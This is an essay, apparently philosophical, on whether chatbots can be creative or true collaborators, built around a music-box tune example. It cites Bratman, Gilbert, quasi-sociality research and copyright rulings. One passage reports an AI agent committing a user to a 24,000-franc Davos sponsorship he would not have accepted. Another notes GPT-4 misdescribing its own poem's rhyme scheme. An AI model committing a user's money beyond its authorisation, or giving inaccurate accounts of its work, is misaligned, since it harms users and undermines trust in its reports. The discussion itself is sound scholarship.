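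The comparison leaves something out, because a music box is carefully tuned and nobody would call it creative. Its harmony is no accident, but it plays the same 17 seconds whenever somebody winds it. Pearson and colleagues similarly object that a tuned system might produce one good result and then break down, or produce endless near-copies of the same result. This is a little unfair to Langland-Hassan, who requires novel, surprising and valuable products as well as tuning. But they are right that a single good result doesn't show whether there was any tuning behind it, since a monkey at a typewriter will occasionally produce a good poem.

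Langland-Hassan does think that current AI may lack an outlook of its own to express, because its models are trained on more or less everything on the internet. This matters because people care what a work expresses about the individual who made it. He expects that models trained on small, carefully chosen collections might do better. Young's tuning made him a distinctive songwriter, whereas a general chatbot was trained on everybody's songs.

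### The ability to do it again

Pearson, Dennis and Cheong propose that calling an agent creative means crediting it with an internal organisation that enables it to produce new and valuable things repeatedly, and not at random. Nobody can observe this organisation directly, in a person or in a model, so people infer it from signs. The paper lists six: repeated performance, non-random contingency, perceived intention, reflective understanding, design and responsiveness. None is necessary, and a lot of one can make up for the absence of another.

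This neatly explains why intention has seemed so important. When someone says what they are going to make and then makes it, that is excellent evidence that they can. But intention need not be part of creating, just as a driving licence is good evidence that someone can drive but isn't part of driving.

The music-box chatbot does better on some of these signs than on others. Repeated performance is the easiest to check, because the maker can ask for twenty more endings, or open a new chat and ask for a different tune. The maker needs to count the failures, because one good ending out of three is much better evidence of ability than one out of sixty, which may be mostly the result of the maker's sifting.

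Responsiveness is probably the best sign of the chatbot's creativity. When the maker complains that the ending is limp, the chatbot writes one that addresses the complaint. Pearson and colleagues use nearly the same example, of a user who interrupts a story to object that it isn't creative. But the chatbot adapts only to what the maker types, so a squeak that nobody mentions has no effect on the next version.

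A general chatbot's design gives less reason to call it creative than the design of a program built to write tunes. When engineers build a system specifically to produce new and valuable things, a few successes are enough to make people confident in it. The company behind a general chatbot trained it to handle almost any text, and probably nobody there considered combs with 18 teeth.

To assess perceived intention and reflective understanding, the maker can ask the chatbot to state a plan before it writes and to explain its choices afterwards. It will readily do both, but the explanation is a good sign only if it fits the notes. When Langland-Hassan asked GPT-4 in 2023 why it had written a poem as it did, it listed many artistic decisions, including an ABAB rhyme scheme, but the poem rhymed AABB. A current model is less likely to make this mistake, but the maker should still check whether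 the note that supposedly falls an octave does.

Non-random contingency means that the results vary without being mere noise. A machine that follows a fixed routine soon repeats itself, and a purely random one is no better than the cat. The chatbot lies between them, because the software draws each token from among the likely ones. Its output varies because of this draw and because the text in the context window changes. Pearson and colleagues write that the same prompt will hardly ever give the same output twice because input from people continually modifies the parameters of many generative systems. This explanation is wrong, because a deployed chatbot's parameters are its weights, and conversations don't change them. Franceschelli and Musolesi point out in *On the Creativity of AI Agents* that the same is true of agents that look things up and store notes.

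The mistake does little to weaken the account, since Pearson and colleagues also mention the draw, but it makes the chatbot sound more like a partner who develops through the work than it is. The draw itself may not matter much, because engineers can set the software to take the likeliest token every time and the chatbot would still write a new tune for each new request.

After a few evenings, then, the maker has fair grounds for calling the chatbot creative in this sense, and would have better grounds after a few more tunes. People who make one great thing and stop can also be creative in this sense. Pearson and colleagues give the example of Emily Brontë's *Wuthering Heights*. The novel took time, involved many smaller inventions, and followed a plan recorded in biographical documents, so readers can infer that she would have written other good books if she had lived longer. They think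 people call humans creative more readily than AI systems for a similar reason, since people usually know much more about how a human produced the work.

The account counts quite a lot of things as creative. Pearson and colleagues say the agent must work in a goal-directed way, but they explain "goal-directed" as "non-random", which is a much weaker condition. They accept evolution as creative because it has a long record of producing new organisms. Anyone who agreed with Gaut that a tree with an elegant canopy isn't creative will see this as a reason to reject the account, while its defenders see it as an advantage, because some people do call nature creative. The disagreement depends on how much weight ordinary usage should carry.

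### Praise and approval

Stokes and Paul require intention for a different reason. They argue that "creative" is a term of praise, and that people don't deserve praise for what they did by accident. Langland-Hassan answers that the link between creativity and praise is only a habit. People like to praise artists and sensibly don't praise flukes, but a result nobody intended needn't be a fluke.

Pearson and colleagues find this too hasty, because even people who call an AI system creative seem to be saying something positive about it. They suggest that "creative" expresses approval, and that people approve of creative ability because it tends to give them new and valuable things. Approval of a human's creative ability usually takes the form of praise, but approval of a machine's doesn't imply that the machine deserves anything.

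This explains why the maker is pleased with the chatbot, but not why the maker gets praise and the chatbot gets approval. If they are equally good at inventing endings, the difference must come from something other than ability. Presumably the maker earns praise by choosing to give up several evenings for a niece when they could have bought her a book token. Stokes and Paul can reply that this choice is what they mean by agency.

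It's less clear that deserving praise is part of creativity. Pearson and colleagues point out that people also call the design of torture devices creative. They treat such cases as an exception to their claim about approval, but the cases are at least as much of a problem for Stokes and Paul. People who call the inventor of a new torture device creative aren't giving moral credit. At most they admire the inventor's ingenuity, which is an ability. So creativity probably doesn't require deserving praise, and the chatbot could be creative without deserving any.

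### Agency without a mind

Many philosophers would still insist that only an agent can create, and by agency they usually mean a capacity for intentional action, which seems to require beliefs and desires. Helliwell (2025), in *Creativity, Agency, and AI*, replies that a minimal, teleological kind of agency would satisfy the reasons for including agency in a theory of creativity. Roughly, a system has this kind of agency if its behaviour is directed at some end. Helliwell has also argued that AI could have flair, the condition on which Gaut bases his rejection of AI creativity.

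Tom McClelland took up the same problem in "Does artificial creativity require artificial consciousness?", a 2026 paper in *AI & Society*. Pearson and colleagues count him among the philosophers who think AI can be creative without conscious intentions, and they quote his diagnosis of the dispute about agency. McClelland calls it a "dialectical stalemate" because defenders of artificial creativity can simply deny the critics' claim that agency requires consciousness, but the denial gives the critics no reason to change their minds.

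He has more reason than most to want to separate creativity from consciousness, because he thinks nobody can tell whether a machine is conscious. In *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* (2024), he argues that both sides of that debate draw stronger conclusions than the existing evidence supports.

Dropping consciousness from the definition of agency doesn't automatically make the chatbot an agent, however. In *Addressing the “Why?” in Computational Creativity*, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton imagine questioning The Painting Fool, a program that paints portraits, if it had to tell the truth. It painted the sitter that way because it had read a newspaper article, which set its simulated mood. It read the newspaper because its programmer told it to, and the programmer wanted that because the article would give the program an interesting backstory and make it appear more creative. None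 of these reasons is a goal of the program's own. Guckelsberger and colleagues think a system could have its own goals without a human-like mind, but only if, like living things, it had to act to keep itself in existence.

The same questions about the music-box ending lead back to the maker, who asked for it, and to the company, which trained the chatbot to do what users ask. The chatbot's survival doesn't depend on the last note, so it fails this test of agency, even though the test doesn't mention feeling. It would probably pass Helliwell's. In *Rule-Bound Creativity and the Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Thomson-Jones (2026) goes further. She accepts that following rules doesn't prevent creativity, since some human art is made almost entirely that way, but holds that the rules of generative AI only model certain functions of agency and cannot produce agency itself. A functionalist will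 ask what is missing once the model performs all the relevant functions, which leads back to the same stalemate.

Pearson and colleagues try to avoid the question of what agency is. If ability accounts for everything that made intention look necessary, we can call a chatbot creative without settling that question. Their account doesn't fully explain praise, so they haven't quite succeeded, but it leaves less for agency to explain.

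Franceschelli and Musolesi instead distinguish two kinds of creativity. Functionalist creativity depends on observable features of the result, such as whether it is new, surprising and valuable. Ontological creativity depends on the process and the person behind it. They think agents built on language models already have a good deal of functionalist creativity. They doubt that these agents can yet transform a whole field's way of thinking, though they were judging the systems of early 2026, and such limits have often not lasted. Agents fall short of ontological creativity because they lack motivation that comes from the task itself, learning that carries over from one experience to the next, and intentions and a personality of their own. Franceschelli and Musolesi attribute all of these gaps to the absence of consciousness. They conclude that something may be able to *do* creative things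 through intelligence alone, but that on stricter definitions it must also be sentient to *be* creative.

The distinction is useful because it lets people agree that the chatbot wrote a good, new ending while they disagree about whether it has the ontological kind of creativity. But the ontological kind combines things that could occur separately, such as learning from experience and feeling something. If a company updated a model's weights every night from the day's conversations, the model would learn from experience, but we would have little more reason to think it felt anything. The two labels don't settle whether that model would be more creative or merely better trained.

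### What people call creative

Much of the case for loosening the intention requirement rests on how people use the word "creative". Pearson and colleagues searched two corpora for the phrases "creative AI", "creative musician", "creative painter" and "creative engineer". In Google's corpus of printed books, the frequency of "creative AI" rises steeply from about 2017 until the data end in 2022. It also rises up to 2022 in News on the Web, a corpus of online newspapers and magazines. The researchers present these results as suggestive and concede that some uses may come from writers who are neutral or deny that AI is creative, and that even the positive uses may not express a considered opinion.

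Even that may be an overstatement. "Creative AI" is often the name of a type of product or field of work, like "creative software", and someone who writes about creative software isn't crediting it with creativity. People also wrote far more about AI after 2017, so the phrase could have become more common even if the share of writers who think AI is creative stayed the same. Both series also end in the year ChatGPT came out.

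For *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin surveyed 76 people who research or develop AI and 212 members of the public in 2025. Among the public, 74 per cent strongly rejected the idea that AI systems can be creative, compared with 32 per cent of the practitioners. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average answer was 1.50 for the public and 2.53 for practitioners, so the practitioners also leaned towards no. The two groups differed more on this question than on whether AI can make art or be conscious.

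The sample is far from representative. Loakman and Lin recruited through university email lists, Reddit and a survey-exchange site. Most respondents were European, and over half were born between 1981 and 1996. Still, the bias would have to be enormous for the general public to accept what 74 per cent of respondents strongly rejected.

Pearson and colleagues want a theory of creativity that fits the way people use the word, so the survey is a problem for them. Most of the public chose the strongest "no" the survey offered. Pearson and colleagues could reply that people are less sure about AI because they see less of how it works, but then we would expect more hesitant answers.

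Defenders of the intention requirement have appealed to how people use the word "creative". Paul and Stokes thought that calling a sunset creative would be nonsense, and took this to show that creativity needs an agent. If many competent speakers, including philosophers who study creativity, now call AI creative while denying that it has intentions, that argument is much weaker. But this change in usage can't by itself show that AI is creative, just as calling whales fish never made them fish.

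### Creative, and still a tool

In *Creative Agents*, Moruzzi (2023) summarises her July 2021 survey of 161 people. They read two short stories, one about painting a picture and one about discovering a vaccine, in which a human, an AI system or a team of both did the work. They then rated agency, creativity and authorship. Respondents rated AI systems well below humans on agency and creativity. The more agency they saw in someone or something, the more creativity they saw too. This correlation fits two readings. Pearson and colleagues would say that people treat signs of agency as evidence of creative ability, while Gaut would say that people are right to think creativity needs agency.

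In written comments on the teams, most respondents called the AI system a tool and resisted the idea of it as a collaborator. Moruzzi warns that she did the study before the boom in generative AI, and that people who now talk to chatbots in ordinary language might answer differently. She has also become warier of using words like "collaborator" for AI, because they can hide the contribution of the artists, annotators and engineers whose work the systems depend on.

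Her respondents could accept everything that Pearson, Dennis and Cheong say about ability and still call the system a tool. Suppose a program composes a new music-box tune every morning, offers it for sale, and adjusts the next one based on what sold. It performs repeatedly, varies without being random, was designed for the job, and responds to obstacles, so there is a strong case that it has creative ability. But if the maker bought one of its tunes for the niece, the maker would be its customer, and they would not have made anything together.

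## The view that a collaborator must share intentions and answer for the work

On the strict view of collaboration, a composing program and its customer lack a shared intention, which is an intention by two or more parties to do something together. Many people who hold this view add that partners must answer for their part in the work, both to each other and to anyone it affects.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* discusses an example from the philosopher John Searle that supports looking beyond behaviour to decide whether people are acting together. In one scene, people scattered around a park run to a shelter because it has started to rain. In the other, the same people make the same movements as dancers in a piece staged in the park. Only the dancers are doing something together, although a film of the two scenes might look identical. Similarly, a transcript in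 which a chatbot replies just as a good partner would does not show what, if anything, the chatbot was aiming at.

### Bratman's five conditions

The philosopher Michael Bratman worked out an influential version of the strict view in 1992, in a paper he later reprinted, *Shared Cooperative Activity* (1999). He has small ventures in mind, such as singing a duet or painting a house, and sets aside institutions with structures of authority. Two people can paint a house together without cooperating, he points out, because neither may know or care what the other is doing. Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, notes for an MIT course, goes through what Bratman thinks cooperation adds:

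1. Mutual responsiveness. Each partner adjusts to the other's intentions and actions.
2. Commitment to the joint activity. Each intends that the two of them do it, and doesn't just intend their own part.
3. Commitment to mutual support. Each is ready to help the other, at least in some circumstances.
4. Meshing subplans. Each intends that they do it by way of detailed plans that fit together.
5. Common knowledge. All of this is out in the open between them.

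The fourth condition deals with people who agree only on the goal. If one person plans to paint the house entirely green and the other plans to paint it entirely purple, they don't share an intention to paint it. As the encyclopedia's *Notes to Shared Agency* observe, Bratman requires only that they intend their plans to mesh, so partners can share an intention and still coordinate badly.

In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (2022), Bratman refines the account with the example of two people who travel to Boston together. Each must intend that the trip happen partly through the other's intention, so neither can plan to get the other there by throwing them into the trunk of the car. Other things equal, each must also keep this intention if and only if the other does.

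Bratman treats an intention as an element in a system of plans. Someone who intends to visit a sister in Boston next month has to find a way to get there, drops options that conflict with the visit, and doesn't reopen the question without new information. This describes what intentions do, not how having one feels. Computer scientists saw that a machine might have states that work like this. In *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, Grosz and Kraus (1996) wrote a formal specification for computer collaborators that was meant to have the features Bratman required. In their main example, Kate and Dan make dinner together. Kate makes the appetizer, Dan makes the lasagna, they both make the dessert, and they must not need the same pan at once. Each has to intend that the dinner get made and that the other succeed with their part.

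Grosz and Kraus also warned that the abilities needed for collaboration "cannot be patched on, but must be designed in from the start". Companies instead built today's chatbots by training them to predict text and then to be helpful.

### The music-box session, condition by condition

The chatbot does best on mutual responsiveness. It rewrites the limp ending when the maker complains, and the new ending makes the maker rethink the opening. When it misses a squeak, it does so because it can't hear it. But responsiveness alone is not enough for shared activity. Bratman borrows an example from Margaret Gilbert, another philosopher of joint action, of strangers on a crowded sidewalk who constantly adjust to one another's steps without walking together.

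The chatbot fails most clearly on commitment to the joint activity. Suppose that on the third evening the maker types, "Forget the tune, let's write a limerick." A friend who had already given up two evenings would probably ask why, but the chatbot will normally write the limerick. It might object if the maker had told it in advance to hold them to the tune. Even then, it would only be carrying out the maker's earlier decision, as an alarm clock does. The maker's intention also doesn't depend on the chatbot's, since another chatbot would do just as well.

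Part of this failure comes from the model's limited memory, which saved notes mostly solve. The rest comes from the model having no goals of its own, and not obviously from a lack of feeling. A program that kept going back to the tune until it fitted the comb, and turned down requests that got in the way, would be doing what Bratman thinks committed partners do, whether or not it cared.

The chatbot easily meets its half of the condition on mutual support. It will transpose the tune, draft the email to the workshop and explain what an arpeggio is, at any hour. The maker's half is harder to meet, because the maker can help the chatbot as a partner only if it has an aim of its own whose failure could be bad for it. Nothing in the session suggests that it has one. When the maker types out the comb's 18 notes so that the chatbot stops using pitches the box doesn't have, they seem to be just giving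 better instructions.

The subplans mesh, but mostly because the chatbot gives way. If the maker dislikes the low last note, the chatbot writes another. Bratman expects a shared intention to give partners a framework for bargaining, and a friend who was sure about the low note would argue for it. The chatbot can list reasons for the note when asked, but it rarely has a plan that the maker must work around. So there is really one plan, the maker's, and the chatbot fills in some of the details.

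AI agents come closer to having subplans of their own, and these can fail to mesh with the user's. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, retells a *New York Times* story about a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He told the organizers that he couldn't pay, they threatened to bar him, and he ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend. The agent's subplan served the goal he had given it, but he would not have accepted that plan.

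The chatbot and the maker seem well placed to have common knowledge, because they have the same transcript. Bratman now requires only that the relevant facts be largely accessible to each partner, and the transcript helps with that. But people also need to build common ground, which researchers call grounding, and to notice and correct misunderstandings, which they call repair. (Grounding here does not mean the link between symbols and the things they stand for.) *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work* (2026) concludes that work with language models often supports both only weakly.

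*LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (2026) tested pairs that included multimodal models, with one partner describing things and the other identifying them. When the model described and a person matched, accuracy started at 85 per cent and then fell steeply, which didn't happen in any other kind of pair. People normally settle on shared names for things as they go, but here they struggled to. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) analysed nearly 27,000 conversations and found that AI systems reproduced the signals of cooperation, such as politeness, while the work of cooperating could fall to the human.

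These are failures of skill, and better models may make fewer of them. Yao makes a stronger claim, that current AI systems cannot take part in genuine common knowledge at all. He cites a 2004 work for this but doesn't argue for it. Someone who thinks only conscious beings know anything will agree with him, but Bratman's accessibility condition doesn't require that view.

Hardly any of these failures comes from a lack of feeling. To make feeling matter here, one has to claim that intending requires it, which reopens the dispute over whether creating does. Bratman allows that partners may have only implicit intentions about each other's plans. One sign of such intentions is that a partner who lets the other down has a kind of "oh darn it!" reaction. A chatbot probably doesn't have this reaction if it has to be a felt pang, but it can have at least some of it if the reaction is a tendency to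 notice the lapse and make up for it.

### What partners owe each other

Gilbert thinks that intentions and plans leave out something basic. In *Walking Together* (1990), she imagines Sue out for a walk when Jack starts walking next to her. Each hopes the other will stay, and they may even have told each other so. If Jack then draws ahead without noticing, he is being careless about something he wants, but Gilbert says Sue is not yet entitled to rebuke him. She would be if he had asked to join her and she had said yes.

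A joint commitment makes the difference. Gilbert (2022), in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, says that two people form one when each openly expresses readiness for it and both know this. When they share a goal, they commit to endorsing it "as a body", which roughly means that together they must act as a single person with that goal would. Each then owes the other their part and has the standing to demand the other's, and neither can cancel the commitment alone. These obligations are not moral ones, since people who rob a bank together have them too.

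A friend who says they would be happy to help forms a joint commitment with the maker, and the chatbot gives much the same reply. The maker can also rebuke the chatbot. If it brings back the fast repeated notes that the maker ruled out, they can type "I told you not to do that", and it will apologise and take them out. But I think few people would say that the chatbot has the same standing to rebuke the maker. If the maker gives up on the tune after three evenings, a friend who had been helping could fairly ask for an explanation, but the maker would not owe the chatbot one.

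Gilbert could explain some of the maker's freedom to leave by a background understanding. In one of her cases, Patty runs into Fred on Fifth Avenue and they walk on together, on the understanding that they will do so only as long as it suits them both, so Patty can stop whenever she likes. Other philosophers doubt that partners need each other's agreement to leave. The *Shared Agency* entry mentions the proposal that each partner may drop the plan alone when circumstances change. So the maker's freedom to leave doesn't settle whether the chatbot is a collaborator. But while Patty and Fred are walking, each still owes the other something, such as not racing ahead. It is hard to think of anything the maker owes the chatbot, even in the middle of a session.

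The chatbot's lack of goals matters less for Gilbert than for Bratman. She allows that José and Marta can be walking to the bank together even if each secretly hopes not to get there and José plans to complain about his knee. On her view, a partner need not want the tune but must be able to have obligations to the other partner and be owed them in return. That may not require feeling either. Companies feel nothing, yet people make agreements with them and hold them to their word, because a company has people to act for it and money to lose. The chatbot has neither, so it falls short here mainly because it has nothing at stake and no standing to make commitments.

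Bratman denies that partners must owe each other anything. He imagines a string quartet of Ayn Rand readers who insist they have no obligations to one another. They can still play together, because their intentions and plans interlock. If he is right, a maker who owes the chatbot nothing might still be collaborating with it, provided the chatbot met Bratman's conditions.

### Faux peers and functional illusions

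Evans, Robbins and Bryson (2023), in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?*, object to the word "collaboration". They argue that it assumes the parties have, or behave as if they have, similar status as agents capable of comparable intentional action, moral agency or moral responsibility. They describe a machine's position as heteronomy, which means that it may have a good deal of freedom about means, but at least one human always chooses its ends. This fits the music-box session well, since the reasons for the chatbot's ending trace back to the maker and the company.

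Requiring collaborators to have similar status seems too strict, since a famous composer can collaborate with a student. A songwriter working on commission can also collaborate, even though a client sets the goals. The stronger part of the argument is that other people choose the chatbot's goals, and Evans and colleagues point out that their interests may differ from the user's. The company that trained the chatbot wants the user to keep subscribing, whereas working with a student involves no such third party. Evans and colleagues want a sharp line between real and faux peers, to protect human dignity and transparency. They add that workplace AI is mainly an extension of capital, because most people's AI "co-workers" will belong to their employer.

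Their worry about false peers doesn't depend on any theory of joint action. A maker who thinks of the chatbot as a partner may take "that's a lovely ending" as a second opinion and be less careful about playing the ending through.

Yao reaches a similar diagnosis using Bratman's conditions, although his list omits mutual support. He argues that AI agents create a "functional illusion" of shared cooperative activity. They adjust to feedback, break a user's goal into steps and keep track of the context, which looks like responsiveness, interlocking plans and persistence. But in his view they have no commitments and don't form intentions about what "we" will do. Users treat the imitation as real cooperation, so they trust the system more and check it less. Yao is interested in who should be liable when this goes wrong, and he uses the conditions to find where a system departed from what the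 user had authorised. He doesn't have to prove that the cooperation is unreal for that purpose, and he mostly asserts it.

Searle's theory helps explain how the illusion could work. He thinks a person can have the intention "we are pushing the car" even when the other person is only stretching their calves against it, or isn't there at all. Likewise, the maker could sincerely intend that "we" finish the tune while being the only one who intends anything.

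### Who answers for the tune

Answering for a work means giving reasons for how it turned out and taking the credit and the blame. Partners answer to each other, but someone must also answer to the public. A ghostwriter answers to the client and usually not to the reader, so a person can be a real collaborator without being publicly answerable, although a co-author must be.

The chatbot can produce reasons, though they don't always fit the notes. *What Makes Creation Human?* argues that authorship depends on whether a person's own reasons shape the work as it develops. Making the final choice isn't enough, because someone who types many prompts and picks a favourite may never have gone beyond the options the system offered. The person's reasons should be able to form and change along the way, and they should alter the work. The person should also reflect on those reasons and be able to reject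 the system's default direction. A personalised system may record that someone used to like blue, but that is different from understanding why blue is right for this picture.

The maker does well by this standard if the complaint about the ending developed into an idea about how the whole tune should go. The paper doesn't treat the conditions as sufficient for authorship, and they wouldn't determine what to call the chatbot.

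A chatbot can imitate giving reasons more easily than it can imitate taking credit or blame. It can apologise for a bad ending, but it has no reputation among the maker's friends and can't refund the workshop's fee. An AI system with its own insurance fund, from which injured people could claim, would have something to lose in a limited sense, even if it felt nothing. A chatbot that felt regret but had no money or legal standing couldn't compensate a publisher whose song the maker had copied by accident.

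### How publishers, courts and the Copyright Office have decided

Soon after ChatGPT's release, a few papers listed it as an author, and scholarly publishers had to decide quickly whether to allow this. *Nature* ruled it out in January 2023, arguing that authorship carries accountability, and the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, took the same position. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors requires authors to contribute substantially to the work, help draft or revise it, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for it. A language model could arguably do the first two. The committee excludes chatbots because they cannot be responsible for the work's accuracy, integrity and originality, and it tells authors to disclose how they used them.

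The credits in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) are a typical result of this view. A list of contributions gives each of the three researchers roles such as methodology or supervision. In a separate declaration, they say they used ChatGPT, Claude Code and Gemini to improve the language and optimise statistical code, reviewed the results, and "take full responsibility" for the content. A human assistant who had done the same work might well have been named in the acknowledgements.

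Courts have treated blame in much the same way. Yao describes *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case in which lawyers filed a brief citing judicial opinions that ChatGPT had invented. The court found that they had abandoned their role as gatekeepers. A California law, AB 316, now stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves simply by saying that it acted autonomously.

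A January 2025 report by the US Copyright Office concluded that, with the technology then available, prompts alone do not give users enough control to claim authorship of the output. Repeatedly revising a prompt doesn't help, because the user is in effect rolling the dice again. But people keep their rights in any work of their own that is still perceptible in the result, and in their creative changes or arrangements. If four of the chatbot's bars survive unchanged in the niece's tune, she probably has no copyright in those bars but may have some in the arrangement of the whole tune, while the chatbot has none in either.

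In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture with his "Creativity Machine" as its sole author. In March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Copyright Office's refusal. The judges relied on the Copyright Act, which treats authors as able to own property, usually sets the copyright term at the author's life plus 70 years, and lets heirs inherit rights. The Act also defines a joint work as one whose authors intend to merge their contributions into a whole, and the court observed that machines do not intend anything. This definition is close to the second and fourth of Bratman's conditions, and the court, like Yao, took it as obvious that a machine does not meet it.

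The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal in March 2026, so the ruling stands. The ruling doesn't decide how much a person must contribute when they work with an AI system, because Thaler had named the machine as the only author. Jason Allen, who used more than 600 prompts to make a prize-winning picture with the image generator Midjourney, raised that question in a 2024 lawsuit.

These decisions are good evidence about answerability but poor evidence about experience, because none of the institutions had to find out whether a model feels anything. US law can even treat a company as the author of what its staff write at work. Thaler tried to use this rule, but the court replied that the Act only "considers" the employer the author, which assumes that a human did the writing. The decisions also concern authorship, and many collaborators aren't authors, such as the maker's friend who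 suggests one good note over the phone and has no copyright.

### Young children and Wikipedia editors

Strict conditions on shared intention exclude some people whom most of us would call collaborators. A two-year-old who builds a tower with her grandfather probably has no intentions about his intentions, and she isn't planning to make the details of their plans fit together. Some developmental psychologists have used Bratman's definition to describe the joint activities of very young children. If they are right, these children should be able to coordinate plans with a partner, at least in simple situations, which is doubtful.

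Bratman has two answers. One is that the child may consciously think only that "we do this", and the rest may be implicit in how she is disposed to react. The other is that he offers his conditions as sufficient for acting together and leaves open whether they are necessary, since different psychological mechanisms might play the same role in other cases. The second answer protects his theory from the toddler example, but it also means his theory doesn't support the case against the chatbot. Failing to meet a sufficient condition doesn't rule out collaboration, so the chatbot's critics need conditions that every collaborator must meet.

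Gilbert does offer such conditions, since she says that people act together if and only if they act on a joint commitment. Her account has difficulty with large, loosely organized ventures. The legal philosopher Scott Shapiro argues that existing accounts of shared agency can't explain how multitudes of people achieve something together in projects like Wikipedia and open-access software. Gilbert thinks her theory can extend to people who don't know of one another as individuals. But an editor who fixes a date on a Wikipedia page and never comes back has hardly let down the other editors. *Cooperation*, a paper on shared intentions, argues that people can cooperate without them, and can have them and still behave uncooperatively.

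The toddler and the editor show that no single condition on the list is safe from counterexamples, but they support the chatbot's case less than its defenders might hope. The toddler can't mesh plans or answer for the tower, but she wants it to stand and minds when it falls. The editor has made no commitment to anyone, but has their own goals, and other editors can challenge the change and ask for a reason. The chatbot has neither the toddler's wish nor the editor's independence and accountability. It is more responsive than the toddler, and far more responsive than the editor, who may never exchange a word with anyone.

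## The view that collaboration comes in degrees

The grandfather and his two-year-old granddaughter contribute very unequally to their tower, but most people would still say they build it together. If people can work together on such unequal terms, perhaps a person and a chatbot can too. Their sessions may be more than using a tool but less than two friends working together.

### Quasi-sociality

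In *Quasi-Sociality*, the philosophers Anna Strasser and Eric Schwitzgebel (2023) call this middle ground "quasi-social". They discuss the arguments for and against ascribing some quasi-social agency to language models, and consider whether future models could be junior participants in asymmetric joint actions, in which one party contributes much less than the other.

Strasser (2024), in *What are we doing when we interact with LLMs?*, describes quasi-social interactions, in which people use their social skills on a machine whose features make this more than a metaphor. Someone who begs a jammed printer to hurry is also using social skills, but the begging has no effect on the printer. When the maker tells the chatbot why the ending is limp, the explanation affects the new ending, because a different complaint would have produced a different one.

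Strasser asks less of partners than Bratman does, and they don't need to have the same abilities. Both need minimal agency, which doesn't require consciousness or a rich set of beliefs and desires. They also have to coordinate, which involves anticipating each other's next actions, exchanging social information and having a minimal sense of commitment. She takes the idea of minimal commitment from the psychologist John Michael and his colleagues, who hold that either the expectations or the motivation found in an ordinary commitment is enough. Strasser adds that only one participant needs this sense of commitment, and that in the most minimal case it is the human.

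So a maker who comes back on the third evening because "we" ought to finish the tune can supply the commitment for both. A baker may feel much the same about a sourdough starter, so commitment alone can't make an interaction quasi-social. Strasser's other conditions exclude the starter, since it can't anticipate the baker or take in anything the baker tells it. She proposed minimal conditions for artificial partners in *From tools to social agents* (2020), so her approach predates ChatGPT.

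Part of the case for a middle ground comes from how minds develop. Donald Davidson held that nobody can have a single belief or intention on its own. To intend to pour a cup of coffee, a person has to understand that coffee is a liquid, what pouring is, and much else, so he called the difference between having such attitudes and having none "dramatic". Strasser and Wilby, in *The AI-Stance* (2023), reply that this would require a sudden leap from no thoughts to a whole system of them, once in evolution and again in every childhood, but both changes look gradual. They also reject Searle's view that agency depends on biology, because biology may be only one way to achieve it. These are good reasons to expect intermediate cases, but they don't show that a chatbot is one.

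Strasser and Wilby accept, much as Evans and colleagues do, that a machine gets its goals from people. They still think it can be a limited kind of partner, provided that people expect it to be excellent at choosing how to reach goals but unable to evaluate or reconsider them.

The chatbot in the music-box session didn't consider whether the niece would prefer a kite. But their claim about ends fits current chatbots less well. A current chatbot will compare the two presents if the maker asks, and may well recommend the kite, though it has no wish of its own to give the niece anything. Their confidence about means is also risky. They think a system may be so expert that the person can defer to it completely, but this chatbot can't hear whether a repeated note will make the mechanism drag.

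### What small children bring

The comparison with children predates language-model chatbots. Tollefsen (2005), in *Let's pretend! Children and joint action*, argued that standard accounts of joint intention wrongly exclude young children by presupposing a robust theory of mind, meaning a developed understanding of what other people think and intend. She revised Bratman's analysis to fit the abilities children do have.

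The psychologist Malinda Carpenter (2009), in *Just How Joint Is Joint Action in Infancy?*, lists the simpler skills that Tollefsen relied on: seeing the intention in what someone is doing now, looking to others for cues, and attending to the same thing with someone. Carpenter thinks Tollefsen lowered the standard unnecessarily. Nine-month-olds are more patient with an adult who tries and fails to hand them a toy than with one who refuses, and 14-month-olds can tell which of three objects an adult means from what they have done with each one together.

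Carpenter's most useful evidence for the chatbot question is about what children do when a partner stops. Warneken, Chen and Tomasello gave children of 18 and 24 months tasks that took two people, such as bouncing a block on a small trampoline, and had the adult suddenly stop partway through. Every child tried at least once to bring the adult back, for example by pointing at the apparatus or pushing it towards him. When the aim was to get an object out, almost all the children later put it back and did the task again.

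Carpenter saw that a child might want the adult only as a "social tool" for making the block bounce, so she and her colleagues used games that a child could easily play alone. When the experimenter stopped playing, three-year-olds who had agreed to play with her mostly waited for her or called her back, while those who had only played beside her mostly carried on without her. In another study, three- and four-year-olds who had agreed to play together were more likely to hand back their tool or say they were going when they left for a better game.

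If the maker stops replying in the middle of the tune, the chatbot does nothing, because the model runs only when a message arrives. A company could add a feature that sends a reminder the next day ("Shall we finish that ending?"), but this would be poor evidence of commitment, since companies have their own reasons for wanting users back. Tollefsen's argument is therefore weaker support than it seems for counting a chatbot as a partner. She showed that partners don't need sophisticated ideas about other minds. A chatbot can explain commitment better than most adults, but it is short of the motivation to keep a shared activity going, which toddlers have plenty of.

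Franda and Sansò (2025) make a similar objection to quasi-sociality in *Artificial interactive systems as non-social agents*. They think the notion suits young children and animals, whose thinking is limited but whose emotions help them genuinely connect with others. Because they think artificial systems have no emotions, they propose calling these systems "non-social agents", which act with purpose but can't enter into social relations.

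If the sceptics about machine feeling are right, this is a strong objection to the analogy with children, but it may not rule out collaboration. In Carpenter's experiments, the wish to play together keeps the child in the game. A system could stay in the game for other reasons, without connecting with anyone. Whether that would be enough depends on whether we value collaborators for their company or for what they help us make. The maker could reasonably want a friend's company while working on the tune and still be content to get the notes from a chatbot.

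### Sharing a goal without sharing an intention

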